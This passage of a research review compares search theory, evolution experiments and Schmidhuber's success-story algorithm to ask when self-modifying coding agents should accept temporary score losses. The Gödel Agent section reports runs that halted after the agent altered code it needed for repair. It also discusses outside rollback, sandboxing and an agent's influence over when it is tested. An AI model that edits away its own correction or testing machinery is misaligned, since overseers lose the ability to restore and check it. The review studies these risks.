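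These valleys have only one way across, but an agent with many parts may have several. In *Metropolis Random Walks Escape Deep Basins Faster in Higher Dimensions* (2026), Ramachandran and Krishnamachari prove that the time to escape a cube-shaped basin of depth N in D dimensions at temperature T grows as e^(N/T)/N^(D−1). Each extra dimension divides the time by a factor of order N, because the basin's edge offers more exits. At depth 25, with the search accepting one-point losses 55% of the time, escape was 6.6 times faster in two dimensions than in one, and 28.4 times faster in three. In very shallow basins, extra dimensions can slow escape instead. Escape time still grows exponentially with depth, though, and reaching any point on the edge counts as escape, whether or not a better version lies beyond it.

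### Cliffs and jumps

On the path that Oliveto and colleagues built, the search is as likely to propose a step forward as a step back. Other landscapes are less favorable. Doerr and colleagues examined one, the Cliff problem, that seems well suited to the Metropolis rule because the search has to accept only one loss. The score rises with the number of ones until only m digits are still wrong, drops by d points at the next correct digit, and then rises again all the way to the best string.

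The Metropolis search still usually does worse than an elitist search, even at the best temperature. With 150 digits and m = 8, a string just past the drop has 7 wrong digits, so fewer than 5% of proposals correct another digit. The rest lead back over the cliff, and the rule always accepts them because they raise the score. The temperature also has to stay low enough for the search to climb. When d is not a whole number, an elitist search with a well-chosen flip rate beats the Metropolis search by a factor that grows with n/m. When d is a whole number, the Metropolis search can be ahead by at most a constant factor. Doerr and colleagues doubt that cooling would help much, since the search needs a low temperature to reach the cliff, which then makes it hard to step down.

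The Jump problem is harsher, because inside its valley every correct step lowers the score further until the last one. Doerr and Lutzeyer (2024), in *Hyper-Heuristics Can Profit From Global Variation Operators*, studied a cruder rule on it, which accepts any edit with a small fixed probability, however large the loss, and otherwise demands an improvement. Earlier work had shown that this rule crosses cliffs remarkably fast. They proved that it is much slower than an elitist search on Jump if it flips one digit at a time, but at least as good if it can flip several. The table gives average times for a valley of fixed width w that reaches to the best string, without constant factors:

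| Search rule | Cliff | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Elitist, several digits per edit | n^w | n^w |
| Metropolis, one digit | at least n^(w−0.5), apart from logarithms | exponential in n |
| Any loss with fixed probability, one digit | at most n³ | at least n^(2w−1) |
| Any loss with fixed probability, several digits | no comparable bound proved | at most n^w |

A coding agent could encounter both shapes. Adding the line-range tool resembles a cliff, because the score drops once and then rises with each repair. Moving a program to a new internal interface looks more like a jump, since each converted file may break another connection until the last one is done. The search needs to accept only one loss to get past the cliff, but to cross the jump it has to accept one loss after another, even though moving back toward the start would raise the score.

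### Discarding the parent

In comma selection, μ parents produce λ successors each round, and the best μ successors replace the parents, even if the parents scored higher. Plus selection, its elitist counterpart, chooses the next μ parents from the old parents and the successors together.

If each round in the running example tries both single edits, comma selection always reaches D in two rounds. It moves from A to B, because B scores higher than C, and then from B to D. In the third round it discards D and returns to B, so the system needs its saved copy of D.

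*Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, 2020) shows that the freedom to accept a lower score gains essentially nothing on the Jump benchmark for any reasonable choice of μ (the number of parents) and λ (the number of successors). If the successors outnumber the parents by less than a factor of e (about 2.7), the search loses good versions so often that it takes exponential time. If they outnumber the parents by a factor of 2 or more, the search is no faster than plus selection, apart from minor terms. These ranges overlap, so no useful setting remains.

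With many successors, comma selection behaves mostly like plus selection. When each of a parent's n digits flips with probability 1/n, about 37% of successors are exact copies of their parent, so a copy of the best version usually survives. A language model asked to improve a program rarely returns it unchanged, so comma selection would lose a coding agent's best version far more often than in the theory, which could help or hurt the search.

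Discarding parents helps on some landscapes. *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling, 2024) studies a problem where the score is the number of ones in a string of n bits, with bonuses of random size added to scattered strings. Comma selection reached its target in about n·log n evaluations, about as many as it needs without the bonuses. Plus selection moved from one string with a bonus to another with a larger bonus, usually farther from the goal, and its time grew faster than any power of n when the bonuses followed a normal or exponential distribution. When all bonuses are the same size, plus selection is slower than comma selection by a factor of at most about n·log n.

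This landscape resembles a fixed benchmark that overrates some versions by chance, because a string keeps its bonus however often the search tests it. A greedy system could then spend its whole run moving between overrated versions. *When Non-Elitism Meets Time-Linkage Problems* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes another favourable case, in which the score depends on the previous version as well as the current one. Plus selection almost always gets stuck there, while comma selection reaches the best version in polynomial time on average.

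### Taking a larger step

A search can also cross a valley without accepting a lower score, by making several changes before it compares scores. The elitist searches above do this only by chance. If each of n digits flips with probability 1/n, exactly five flip about once in 330 proposals, and exactly ten about once in 10 million. A rule that makes k changes with probability proportional to k^(−1.5) would make five changes in 3.4% of proposals and ten in 1.2%. *Tight Runtime Bounds for Static Unary Unbiased Evolutionary Algorithms on Linear Functions* (2023) describes such heavy-tailed rules as massively better at escaping local optima. These rules still pick the changes at random, so if crossing the valley takes one particular pair out of 20 possible changes, a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 190 chance of being the right one.

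An improver that plans ahead can deliberately choose two changes that help only when made together. In *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026), a language model writes a program that predicts how the search will respond to each step size. At the edge of a Jump valley two digits wide, the program correctly predicted that only a two-digit step would help. The adaptive rules in the comparison instead shrank their steps when progress stalled. The language model needed a table of observed moves for this problem, because valley crossings are hard to work out from the mathematical definition alone.

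Another method makes a large change, repairs the result and only then compares scores. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) has a language model write two routines, one that disturbs a solution and one that improves it locally. The search keeps the outcome only if it beats the best solution so far, so its acceptance rule is as strict as the greedy one. In the running example, the agent would add the tool, make an edit or two to fix what broke, and then compare the result, which would probably be D, with A.

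Larger steps are more likely to break the program because they contain more changes. If A, which succeeds three times in ten, makes both changes without a check between them, 9% of its attempts work, so it needs about 11 attempts, or 22 edits. If the system checks after each edit that the program still runs, and retries only the edit that failed, A needs about 7 edits. If B, which succeeds five times in ten, writes the second edit, the total falls to about 5. For a change in ten parts, A needs about 170,000 attempts of ten edits each without the checks, and about 33 edits with them. So it makes sense to postpone comparing scores but keep the quick check that the program runs.

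Larger steps and accepted losses also work together. On Jump, the rule that Doerr and Lutzeyer analysed does well because it crosses the valley in several moderate steps and accepts the loss at each one. *SMCEvolve* (2026) applies the same combination to programs written by a language model, with proposals that range from small edits to complete rewrites and a rule related to the Metropolis rule for deciding which ones to accept.

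### From digit strings to agents that edit code

These theorems assume small random moves, and a language model's edits are neither small nor random. After adding the line-range tool, a model that reads the failed tests is more likely to correct the instructions than to remove the tool again, which makes it easier to get past the lower score than the theory suggests. The model may also add the tool and correct the instructions at the same time, which would avoid the lower score.

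The theory also assumes that the same process generates proposals at every point in the search, but each edit a self-modifying agent accepts changes the program that writes the next edit. An agent that has damaged its own editing tool may be unable to write the repair, whereas a random walk over strings can always flip a digit back. The Metropolis rule would accept that damage as readily as any other change that lowers the score by the same amount, so it is safe for such an agent only if something outside the agent can restore an earlier version.

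Scores in the theory are also exact. On a noisy benchmark where 22 tasks change their result, a B that is truly four points worse still scores higher than A about 14% of the time. Even the greedy rule therefore accepts this B about as often as the Metropolis rule does at T = 2.

The assumption that evaluations take little time or money fails most clearly. A bound of n³ tests is good by this field's standards, but for 100 digits it means a million tests. *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026) reports a system that spends most of its time evaluating programs and stops after accepting about a thousand. *TurboEvolve* (2026) lists the number of samples needed and the variation between runs as the two main limits on using such systems in practice. In the running example, the Metropolis search at T = 2 needed an average of 26 proposals when only two edits were possible.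 If 18 other edits are equally likely to be proposed and the search rejects them all, the average rises to about 260 proposals, which would cost roughly $120,000 at the price Robeyns and colleagues paid.

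## Harmful mutations and later gains in evolution experiments

Biologists can test directly whether losses help descendants, because microbes and self-copying programs multiply fast enough to run an experiment for thousands of generations and then repeat it from the same point. They measure fitness, which is roughly how fast an organism multiplies compared with its competitors. A mutation is harmful if it lowers fitness when it first appears, so it corresponds to edits like the one that turns A into B.

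### Populations without harmful mutations

The most direct test is to prevent harmful mutations and see whether the population ends up better or worse. Nobody can do this with living cells, but Covert, Lenski and colleagues did it in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013) with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. The details below come from Covert's earlier dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010).

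The software, Avida, held up to 10,000 programs of 50 instructions each. A program's fitness was its processor speed divided by the number of cycles it needed to copy itself. Programs could become fitter by copying themselves in fewer cycles or by performing logic tasks that raised their speed. The easiest of the nine tasks doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. Each new program had a 25% chance of a random change to one instruction.

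Before a mutant entered the population, Covert ran it on a separate virtual processor and compared its fitness with its parent's. In the control populations, every viable mutant could enter. In the others, when a mutation was harmful, the software either restored the parent's code or drew new mutations until it found one that wasn't harmful. Covert tried both methods because restoring the code reduces the supply of new variants, while drawing again maintains the supply but produces more lethal mutations. Other versions also replaced lethal mutations or allowed fitness losses of less than 1%. Each of these five treatments had 50 populations, which evolved for about 45,000 generations.

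The controls reached significantly higher fitness than the populations in all five treatments. Every treatment had at least one population that matched the best controls, so fitness that high could be reached without any loss along the way, but most populations didn't get there in time. Blocking only lethal mutations made no significant difference, which suggests that the act of blocking mutations did not itself lower fitness. When Covert blocked neutral mutations (those with no effect on fitness) as well as harmful ones, the populations hardly adapted.

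Covert also traced the most common program at the end of each control run back through its ancestors. Mutations that had lowered fitness by more than 1% when they appeared were still present only if a later mutation had made them beneficial. In one lineage, the harmful mutation undid an earlier improvement to the copying code. That improvement had spread widely, but it made EQU very hard to evolve.

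In a later blog post, Covert called such cases "extremely rare events" and wrote that it is impossible to predict which harmful mutation will turn out to be useful. The experiment therefore supports allowing some losses, but it gives no reason to expect any particular loss to lead to a gain.

### How a population crosses a valley

A population can cross a fitness valley without its typical member ever getting worse. Suppose nearly all the programs are type A, and the fitter type D is two mutations away, through the less fit type B. A few B programs keep appearing and dying out. If one of them acquires the second mutation before its line dies out, D can spread through the population. Covert calls this process stochastic tunnelling, a name given by Iwasa and colleagues.

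Its rate per generation is approximately

rate ≈ N·u₁ × 1/s × u₂ × ρ

N is the population size and u₁ is the chance that a new program has the first mutation, so N·u₁ new lines of B start in each generation. B's fitness is lower than A's by a fraction s. A line of B therefore shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − s per generation, and contains 1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … = 1/s programs over its whole existence. Each of these has a chance u₂ of producing D. Finally, ρ is the chance that D's descendants take over, since most new types die out by bad luck even if they are fitter. (The formula requires B to be rare and s to be well above √(u₂ρ).)

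In Covert's populations, a given instruction changed with probability 0.005. If 25 other instructions could replace it, each particular change had a probability of 0.0002. Suppose that B is 5% less fit than A and D is 5% fitter, which makes ρ about 0.1. Two new lines of B then start each generation, and about 40 B programs exist at any time. D appears about once every 125 generations and takes over after about 1,250 generations on average. Until then, B programs make up 0.4% of the population and lower its average fitness by only 0.02%.

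| Route from A to D | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|
| One intermediate type, as fit as A | about 100 |
| One intermediate type, 5% less fit | 1,250 |
| One intermediate type, 10% less fit | 2,500 |
| Two intermediate types in a row, each 5% less fit | about 310,000 |
| B takes over the whole population first | practically forever |

Unlike under the Metropolis rule, doubling the depth of the valley only doubles the wait, but each additional harmful step multiplies it by 250.

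Covert, Lenski and colleagues found that harmful mutations helped less, or not at all, when the researchers substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate. The formula also helps to explain this effect. At a tenth of the original rate, the wait in the example grows a hundredfold, to 125,000 generations, which is longer than the experiment. At a very high rate, new harmful mutations probably ruin many promising lineages before they can spread.

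Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, found a similar upper limit in simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules, whose fitness depended on how closely their folded shape matched a target. Average final fitness rose as the mutation rate went from 0.01 to 0.32 mutations per molecule per generation, and collapsed at 0.95. Some harmful mutations spread through the whole population, and later mutations made more than half of these beneficial while they were spreading. But only about one in 100,000 of all mutations, harmful or beneficial, spread that far.

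In a small enough population, a less fit variant can replace a fitter one by chance. *The inevitability of unconditionally deleterious substitutions during adaptation* (2013) shows that, in many theoretical settings, the first mutation to take over is usually harmful, even when fitness is expected to rise in the long run. One proof covers models where mutations are rare and a mutant's fitness is unrelated to its parent's. A self-editing agent's score is usually close to its parent's, so that proof may not apply to it.

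### The bacteria that came from behind

The best-known biological case comes from an experiment by Richard Lenski's group, which has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* evolving since 1988 and frozen samples along the way. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived bacteria from generation 500 of one population. They used the population's later history to pick two clones of types that would take over and two of types that would die out.

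All four clones were 13% to 23% fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were on average 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the winners would have disappeared within about 350 generations.

To test whether the winners had won by luck, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each clone and let all 40 evolve for 883 generations. The winners' first beneficial mutation was larger than the losers' by 1.8 percentage points on average, but this still left them about 4.5% less fit. By the end, the winners' descendants were about 2.1% fitter on average, though some of them were less fit than some of the losers' descendants. If the gap closed steadily, the two groups were equally fit after about 660 generations, so a comparison after 500 would still have favored the losers.

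Part of the cause was a single gene, *topA*, which affects how tightly the DNA is coiled. The winners and losers both had a mutation in it, but the two mutations changed neighbouring amino acids in the protein. In the replays, 6 of the 20 populations descended from the winners acquired mutations in another gene, *spoT*, and none of the 20 descended from the losers did. When Woods and colleagues inserted a *spoT* mutation from the original experiment into both types, it gave a large benefit to the winners' type and no significant benefit to the losers'. Further tests showed that the losers' version of *topA* removed most or all of the benefit. The winners did not mutate faster. Four of their sequenced descendants had 16 new mutations in total, and four of the losers' had 15.

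This is strong evidence that current fitness can rank lineages wrongly, but it isn't an example of a harmful mutation that led to later gains. As far as Woods and colleagues could tell, the winners had only made smaller gains. The case is closer to the choice between A and E in the running example, where E scores higher but is harder to improve. That comparison is also imperfect, at least for the gene *topA*. The winners' *topA* mutation, which left more room for improvement, also gave the larger immediate benefit when Woods and colleagues put each version into the original ancestor by itself.

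A lower starting point can also make a lineage seem more promising than it is. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring pattern in which less fit strains tend to gain more from their next beneficial mutations. In *The SOS response increases bacterial fitness, but not evolvability*, a bacterial strain that started 8% less fit than the normal one improved faster under a low dose of antibiotic. After 190 generations, the two were about equally fit, and the strain that started behind showed no sign of greater potential.

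The winners studied by Woods and colleagues are more convincing because they overtook their rivals. In the running example, if B's line gains 1.5 points per edit while A's gains 1, B could just be repairing its own damage during the first eight edits. Expecting the faster rate to continue after that requires another reason, such as evidence that B's edits still work more often than A's once B has regained the four points.

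### When current fitness decides

Lineages usually have to survive competition until any later gain arrives, and many don't. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) studied this with Avida in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*. A program's mutation rate affects how its descendants change, so it is a simple counterpart of an agent's ability to edit itself. A high rate lowers fitness immediately, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful, while its benefits come later.

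Clune and colleagues first fixed the mutation rate at 15 values and ran 50 populations at each. After about 15,000 generations, fitness was highest at around 4.6 mutations per program per generation. They then let the rate evolve, starting either above or below that value. In both cases the rate ended far below the best rate, and populations that started above the best rate passed through it on the way down. Fitness also ended far lower than at the best fixed rate. The average logarithm of final fitness was 14.45 at the best fixed rate, 4.61 in the populations that started with a high rate, and 1.23 in those that started with a low one.

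Clune and colleagues showed why by having programs with the best long-term mutation rate compete directly against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations. In the earlier runs, the best long-term rate did not produce the highest fitness until about generation 230, almost 200 generations after a lineage with that rate would have gone extinct.

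Clune and colleagues also built simpler landscapes in which they could choose the width of the valley. With a narrow valley or none, selection found a mutation rate close to the best one. With wider valleys, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell, because a useful mutant took longer to appear. In one set of 250 contests, the lineage with the best rate won 149 times and a lineage with a quarter of that rate won 24 times. When one member of the first lineage started on the far side of the valley, that lineage won 242 times and the other never won.

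High mutation rates can spread for a while along with the beneficial mutations they produce, and several populations in the long-term *E. coli* experiment evolved much higher rates. But the higher rate reduced short-term fitness by about 1%, according to the experiment's website, and this loss mattered more once improvement slowed down. In one population, two lineages independently evolved mutation rates about half as high, which also halved the fitness loss, and they displaced the earlier type. Researchers still debate whether selection adjusts mutation rates to suit long-term adaptation, as *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* notes.

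Current fitness predicted later success even better in the yeast competition. Khristich and colleagues mixed more than 300 natural strains and let them compete in six growth media, with 20 replicates in each. In two media, a single strain won so quickly that the researchers stopped early. In the other four, the competition lasted up to about 720 generations. Every strain that made up at least 1% of any population at the end had started in the top 5% for fitness in that medium.

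Later mutations did change the order among those leaders. One strain apparently acquired a very beneficial mutation after falling below 0.1% of its population, and then rose sharply. Most of the other strains had no such chance, because diversity fell most steeply in the first 80 generations or so. The experiment therefore shows that poor starters seldom survive open competition, but not how well they would have done with the protection an archive provides. The strains also differed greatly in fitness, so the results offer little guidance about accepting a score that is only a few points lower.

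Valley-crossing examples leave out the harm that harmful mutations can do. In simulations by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2011), reported in *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, harmful mutations slowed adaptation when they were frequent. Moderately harmful ones did the most damage, because selection quickly removed the very harmful ones and the mildest had little effect even when they spread. In one case, average fitness slowly declined despite a steady supply of beneficial mutations. But the simulations assumed that each mutation has the same proportional effect whatever other mutations are present, so there were no valleys to cross and a harmful mutation could never become useful. In Covert's experiment, which did have valleys, the benefit of harmful mutations outweighed the harm.

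It is also uncertain how often real organisms need to cross deep valleys. In *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) review experiments that measured the fitness of many genetic variants. One covered more than 260,000 versions of a bacterial enzyme involved in antibiotic resistance. The enzyme's fitness landscape had many local peaks, yet many paths still led uphill to the highest one without crossing a deep valley. Li and colleagues caution that such maps depend on the environment and on simplified laboratory measurements, so a path open in the laboratory may be closed in nature.

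### Selection among whole lineages

Selection can favour adaptability when a lineage's survival depends on what its descendants become. Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. As Li and colleagues describe it, the experiment forced populations to switch back and forth between two ecological states. A lineage that failed to produce the next required type died out, and a successful lineage replaced it.

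One lineage evolved a short repeated DNA sequence in a regulatory gene. Copying errors are common in such repeats, so mutations could easily switch the gene on and off, which let the lineage adapt quickly to each change in conditions. In Clune's experiment, programs that produced more variation lost to competitors before the variation could help them. Barnett and colleagues let lineages survive only if they produced a particular variant, and the ability to produce it evolved.

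The environment alternated between the same two states, so the bacteria became good at making one change and reversing it, rather than at adapting in general. A self-modifying agent that repeatedly faced the same few benchmarks might similarly become quick at adapting to those benchmarks without getting better at improving itself in other ways.

Greater adaptability doesn't always require sacrificing current performance. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which a yellow fluorescent protein evolved under strong selection and then had to evolve a new colour. Strong selection had favoured proteins that folded more reliably and tolerated more mutations, which helped them change colour sooner. Similarly, a coding agent with clear code and good tests might score higher now and be easier to modify later.

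### From populations to coding agents

Designed agents may have a much higher chance of the second mutation, u₂ in the tunnelling formula, than evolving populations do. In evolution this chance is tiny because mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs. If a language model that reads B's failed tests corrects the instructions one time in five, the repair takes five edits on average. Covert's conclusion that nobody can tell in advance which losses will prove useful may therefore be too pessimistic for agents, although a model's explanation of why an edit should help is still only a prediction.

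The factor 1/s reflects how long B's line lasts before competitors eliminate it. A stored copy of B does not die out, however low its score. Evolution has no such store, and the bacteria from generation 500 could evolve again only because researchers had frozen them. For an agent with an archive, the limit on B is the number of edits the system allots to it.

That number is small because coding agents lack the enormous populations that make tunnelling possible. In the example based on Covert's experiment, D took over after about 1,250 generations of some 2,500 mutants each, or about 3 million mutants in total. Making that many edits would cost roughly $1.5 billion at the price per edit that Robeyns and colleagues paid. A population can also explore B with 0.4% of its members, whereas a system limited to 50 edits uses 2% of them each time it builds on B.

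Clune's result applies most directly to self-modifying agents, because a greedy rule can discard good improvers whether or not mutations are random. Barnett's experiment suggests a remedy: choose among lineages by what their descendants achieve, which is also the idea behind clade-based estimates for software agents. This remedy requires enough lineages, and enough time for each, to distinguish an adaptable lineage from a lucky one. Woods and colleagues used ten replays per clone, but the better clones still did not win every comparison.

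## Undoing changes that have not paid off

Woods and colleagues could replay evolution from frozen samples, but an agent that learns while it works can't return to the moment before an edit to see what would have happened without it. It can also rarely prove in advance, as a Gödel machine would, that the edit will help. It can instead make the edit, record the rewards that follow, and restore the old code if they don't improve enough.

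This is the idea behind the success-story algorithm. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) described the first version. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) generalized it to work with many kinds of learner.

### The stack and the test

The learner runs once, from time 0 to time T, and R(t) is the total reward it has collected by time t. Its policy consists of adjustable parts, such as the probability of choosing each instruction. Before the learner changes a part, the algorithm saves the old value on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. The stack also contains checkpoints, each recording a time t and R(t).

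A test at time t works as follows:

1. The algorithm finds the latest checkpoint, at time t′, and the one before it, at time t″. If there is no earlier checkpoint, t″ is 0.
2. It checks whether reward per step has been higher since t′ than since t″, that is, whether (R(t) − R(t′))/(t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″))/(t − t″).
3. If so, the changes made since t′ stay in force. The algorithm adds a checkpoint for the current time, and the learner carries on.
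4. If not, the algorithm restores every value saved since t′, deletes that checkpoint and repeats the test on the next older one. If none remains, it adds a checkpoint for the current time and stops.

The surviving checkpoints t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, from oldest to newest, then satisfy the success-story criterion:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ)

Reward has come in faster since each surviving checkpoint than since the one before it. The time the learner spends on learning and testing counts too, so a change that needs a lot of computation has to bring in more reward to be kept.

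### A loss that takes 60 steps to repay

Suppose a learner earns 0.5 points per step until step 100, when it sets its first checkpoint and makes a change. Its reward falls to 0.3 per step for 40 steps and then rises to 0.9. The result depends on when the next test takes place:

| Test at step | Total reward | Per step since the change | Per step since the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 62 | 0.30 | 0.44 | undone |
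| 150 | 71 | 0.42 | 0.47 | undone |
| 160 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undone (tie) |
| 200 | 116 | 0.66 | 0.58 | kept |

By step 140, the learner has earned 8 points less than it would have at the old rate. It then earns 0.4 points per step more than the old rate, so it needs another 20 steps to make up the loss. A test before step 160 will therefore undo the change, while a later one will keep it. In general, if a change lowers reward by d per step for m steps and then raises it to g per step above the old rate, a test will keep the change only if it comes more than m(1 + d/g) steps after the change. If the later gain were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the change would take 120 steps to break even instead of 60.

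This rule can undo a change that has started to help. At the step 150 test, the learner is already earning almost twice its old rate, but the algorithm still undoes the change because the average includes the 40 bad steps.

### Choosing when to test

No fixed delay suits every change, because nobody knows in advance how long the benefit will take to arrive. Schmidhuber therefore let the learner influence the timing. The 1994 algorithm tests after every instruction, except while the learner is making a series of changes to itself, which it ends with a special instruction. In the 1997 self-modifying learner, this instruction can also set how many more rewards must arrive before the next test, and it blocks further changes until then.

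One reason for the delay is that rewards may come long after the behaviour that earned them. Another is that some changes, like the editing tool and its instructions, help only when combined. A test between those two edits would undo B before the agent could reach D, but if the agent makes both in one series, the algorithm evaluates them together.

The same freedom can keep a bad change in place longer. If reward in the example stayed at 0.3, a test at step 140 would limit the loss to 8 points, but a test at step 200 would let it reach 20. The policy that influences the test date is also the one the change has just altered. The learner can't postpone tests forever, though, because every instruction, including the one that ends a series, keeps a small minimum probability. Waiting also uses up time, so a policy that earns little while delaying a test is likely to fail it.

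Schmidhuber (2011) wrote in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that the method automatically learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The criterion doesn't guarantee this, because it keeps any timing habit that was followed by faster reward. A learner that got lucky with short waits before evaluation may keep using them for some time.

### Maze and function experiments

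Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm on a learner that searched for short programs to steer an agent through a maze. Each time the learner found a program that reached a goal, the learner raised the probabilities of that program's instructions, which was meant to speed up later searches. The learner had to find four goals, then five, six and seven, with ten rounds for each set.

When the learner carried its probabilities over from one set to the next, undoing reduced the total for the whole sequence from 1.82 million steps to 873,000, and the number of adjustments in force at the end from 996 to 63. When the learner started afresh with each new set, undoing reduced the total from 1.67 million steps to 1.05 million. These results use the best learning rate for each method. Undoing also made the choice of rate less important. Without it, the learner that carried its probabilities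 over failed to find many goals at high rates, but with it, that learner found them all at every rate.

In one case, after finding the shortest program for the fifth goal, the learner came to favour instructions that slowed its search for the sixth. When too little new reward followed, the algorithm undid some of these adjustments, and the learner found the sixth goal sooner. This is the reverse of the running example, because the adjustments followed a success and became harmful later.

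In another experiment, the learner wrote its own changes. It had to compute five increasingly difficult functions, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸, using a few basic instructions. It learned the hardest one almost perfectly after about 100 million trials, whereas Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷. The learner changed itself about 500,000 times, but only about 200 of those changes remained at the end. It made such changes more often soon after the start than near the end, when little was left to learn. But the comparison with random search doesn't show how much of the advantage came from undoing changes and how much from the gradual increase in difficulty.

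The maze results are good evidence that undoing changes can speed up learning, but weaker evidence about temporary drops in score, because neither experiment measured how many of the surviving changes had lowered reward at first.

### Temporary drops in Gödel Agent

An early experiment with language models counted temporary losses. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that could read and rewrite its own code while running, including the code that controlled how it improved itself. In the main experiment, the agent scored 64% on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, compared with 28% for the simple step-by-step prompting it started from.

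They then ran the agent 100 times on MGSM. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 runs, and 14 runs ended below their starting level, so at least 78 runs had a drop but didn't finish below where they started. Four runs stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had modified the code it needed for further improvement.

Yin and colleagues take these results as a sign that the agent can change direction or return to an earlier version when performance falls, but the results don't show that the drops helped. Some drops were probably noise, since validation in the main experiment used only 128 questions. An agent that made a bad edit and then reversed it would also show a temporary drop, but that drop wouldn't have led to a higher score.

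Unlike the success-story algorithm, Gödel Agent had no separate rule that undid failed changes. It was prompted to backtrack or restore the original state if a bug persisted, but it decided whether to do so. A separate mechanism caught errors during execution and passed them to the agent's next step. Without that mechanism, accuracy on MGSM was 49% instead of 64%. A rule outside the agent's control could have restored the starting version in most of the 14 runs that ended with a lower score than they started with.

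Later systems mostly avoid the need to undo changes because they start new edits from stored versions. Because their tests are repeatable, they can also compare two versions on the same tasks under the same conditions, which a learner with a single history can't do. The timing of tests still matters. The systems of Robeyns and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues test each new version on several tasks as soon as they create it. Wang and colleagues point out that, with this approach, a version that has failed nine tasks in a row is still tested on more, while an older, more promising version gets no tests. Their own system decides after each test whether to run another or create a new version.

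Repeatable tests have a drawback too. These systems evaluate a change by its score on a benchmark, which can measure the wrong thing, while the success-story algorithm uses the reward the agent actually earns.

### Comparing the present with the past

The success-story algorithm can't separate the effect of a change from other events after it. Suppose a change has no effect, but the tasks become easier at the same moment and reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The algorithm will keep the change at every later test. If the tasks become harder and reward falls to 0.4, the algorithm will undo the latest change at every test, even if reward would have fallen to 0.2 without that change.

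Schmidhuber replies that a learner without further knowledge can't tell whether reward fell because the tasks changed or because of its own earlier actions. It can only keep what has worked best so far. When the tasks change, the algorithm tends to undo changes from the newest backwards until the remaining ones suit both the old tasks and the new. But if reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, no change can last. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that the method makes little sense in such an environment.

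Even when the tasks stay the same, past scores can be the wrong comparison, because the agent might have started to improve without the edit being tested. Suppose A scored a steady 40 before the edit that created B, and reward equals the score. B's line starts at 36 and gains 1.5 points per edit, so its average passes 40 after six further edits, and a test against past scores would then keep it. But if A's line would have started to gain 1 point per edit, B's line needs more than 16 edits to earn more in total. A test after ten edits would therefore keep B even though the agent would have earned more by then by staying with A.

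### Credit and blame for successive changes

Each change is credited with all the reward the learner earns after it, including reward earned after later changes. This is deliberate, because an early change may be valuable mainly for the later ones it makes possible. But a bad later change can also lower the reward credited to a good earlier one.

Suppose the change in the example survives the test at step 200, when the learner is earning 0.9 points per step. The learner then makes a second change, which cuts reward to 0.2 points per step. If the next test comes at step 250, it undoes only the second change. If the next test comes at step 300 instead, reward per step is 0.20 since the second change, 0.43 since the first and 0.45 since the start, so the test undoes the second change and then the first.

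A later success can also protect a useless or harmful change. Schmidhuber acknowledges this but expects limited damage, because later improvements must have more than made up for any harm, and the learner can still reverse the change by making another.

In the 1994 experiments, the algorithm hardly ever undid anything except the ten most recent successful series of changes. Schmidhuber concluded that a stack of limited size, which gradually discards its oldest entries, would be good enough in practice. The older changes may have been good, but later successes may also have protected them, since the algorithm can't undo an old change without first undoing every newer one.

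### Losses that cannot be undone

Undoing a change restores the old policy but not the reward lost in the meantime. It also doesn't reverse the agent's effects on the world, as Schmidhuber notes. If a coding agent goes back from B to A, it recovers its old editing tool, but any user files that B garbled stay garbled unless somebody has a backup.

The mechanism that undoes changes must also keep working after they are made. In the 1994 design, the learner can't modify the procedure that tests changes and restores old values, so even a very bad policy can't disable it. Gödel Agent could modify the code it relied on for repairs, which helps explain why some of its runs stopped for good.

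Ren and colleagues describe changes to an agent's scaffold as typically easier to reverse than changes to its model, though a system that saves the old weights can restore them.

If a change affects only the agent's own code and its score on a test, the only harm it can do is to lower the reward until the system undoes it. An agent that can delete data or spend money can do more harm than that. Yin and colleagues recommend that agents modify themselves in an isolated sandbox, where a bad edit can't cause such damage before anyone has tested it.

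## Keeping lower-scoring versions as parents

The success-story algorithm has a single current policy, so it must either keep a doubtful change in force or undo it. An archive lets the system keep B, the lower-scoring version, while still using A. Building on B leaves fewer edits for A and its descendants, so the system has to decide how often to use B as a parent.

### Novelty search and the deceptive maze

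The case for building on lower-scoring versions comes largely from evolutionary computation. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that a score meant to guide a search towards a goal can prevent the search from reaching it. They call such a score deceptive because it leads the search away from the goal.

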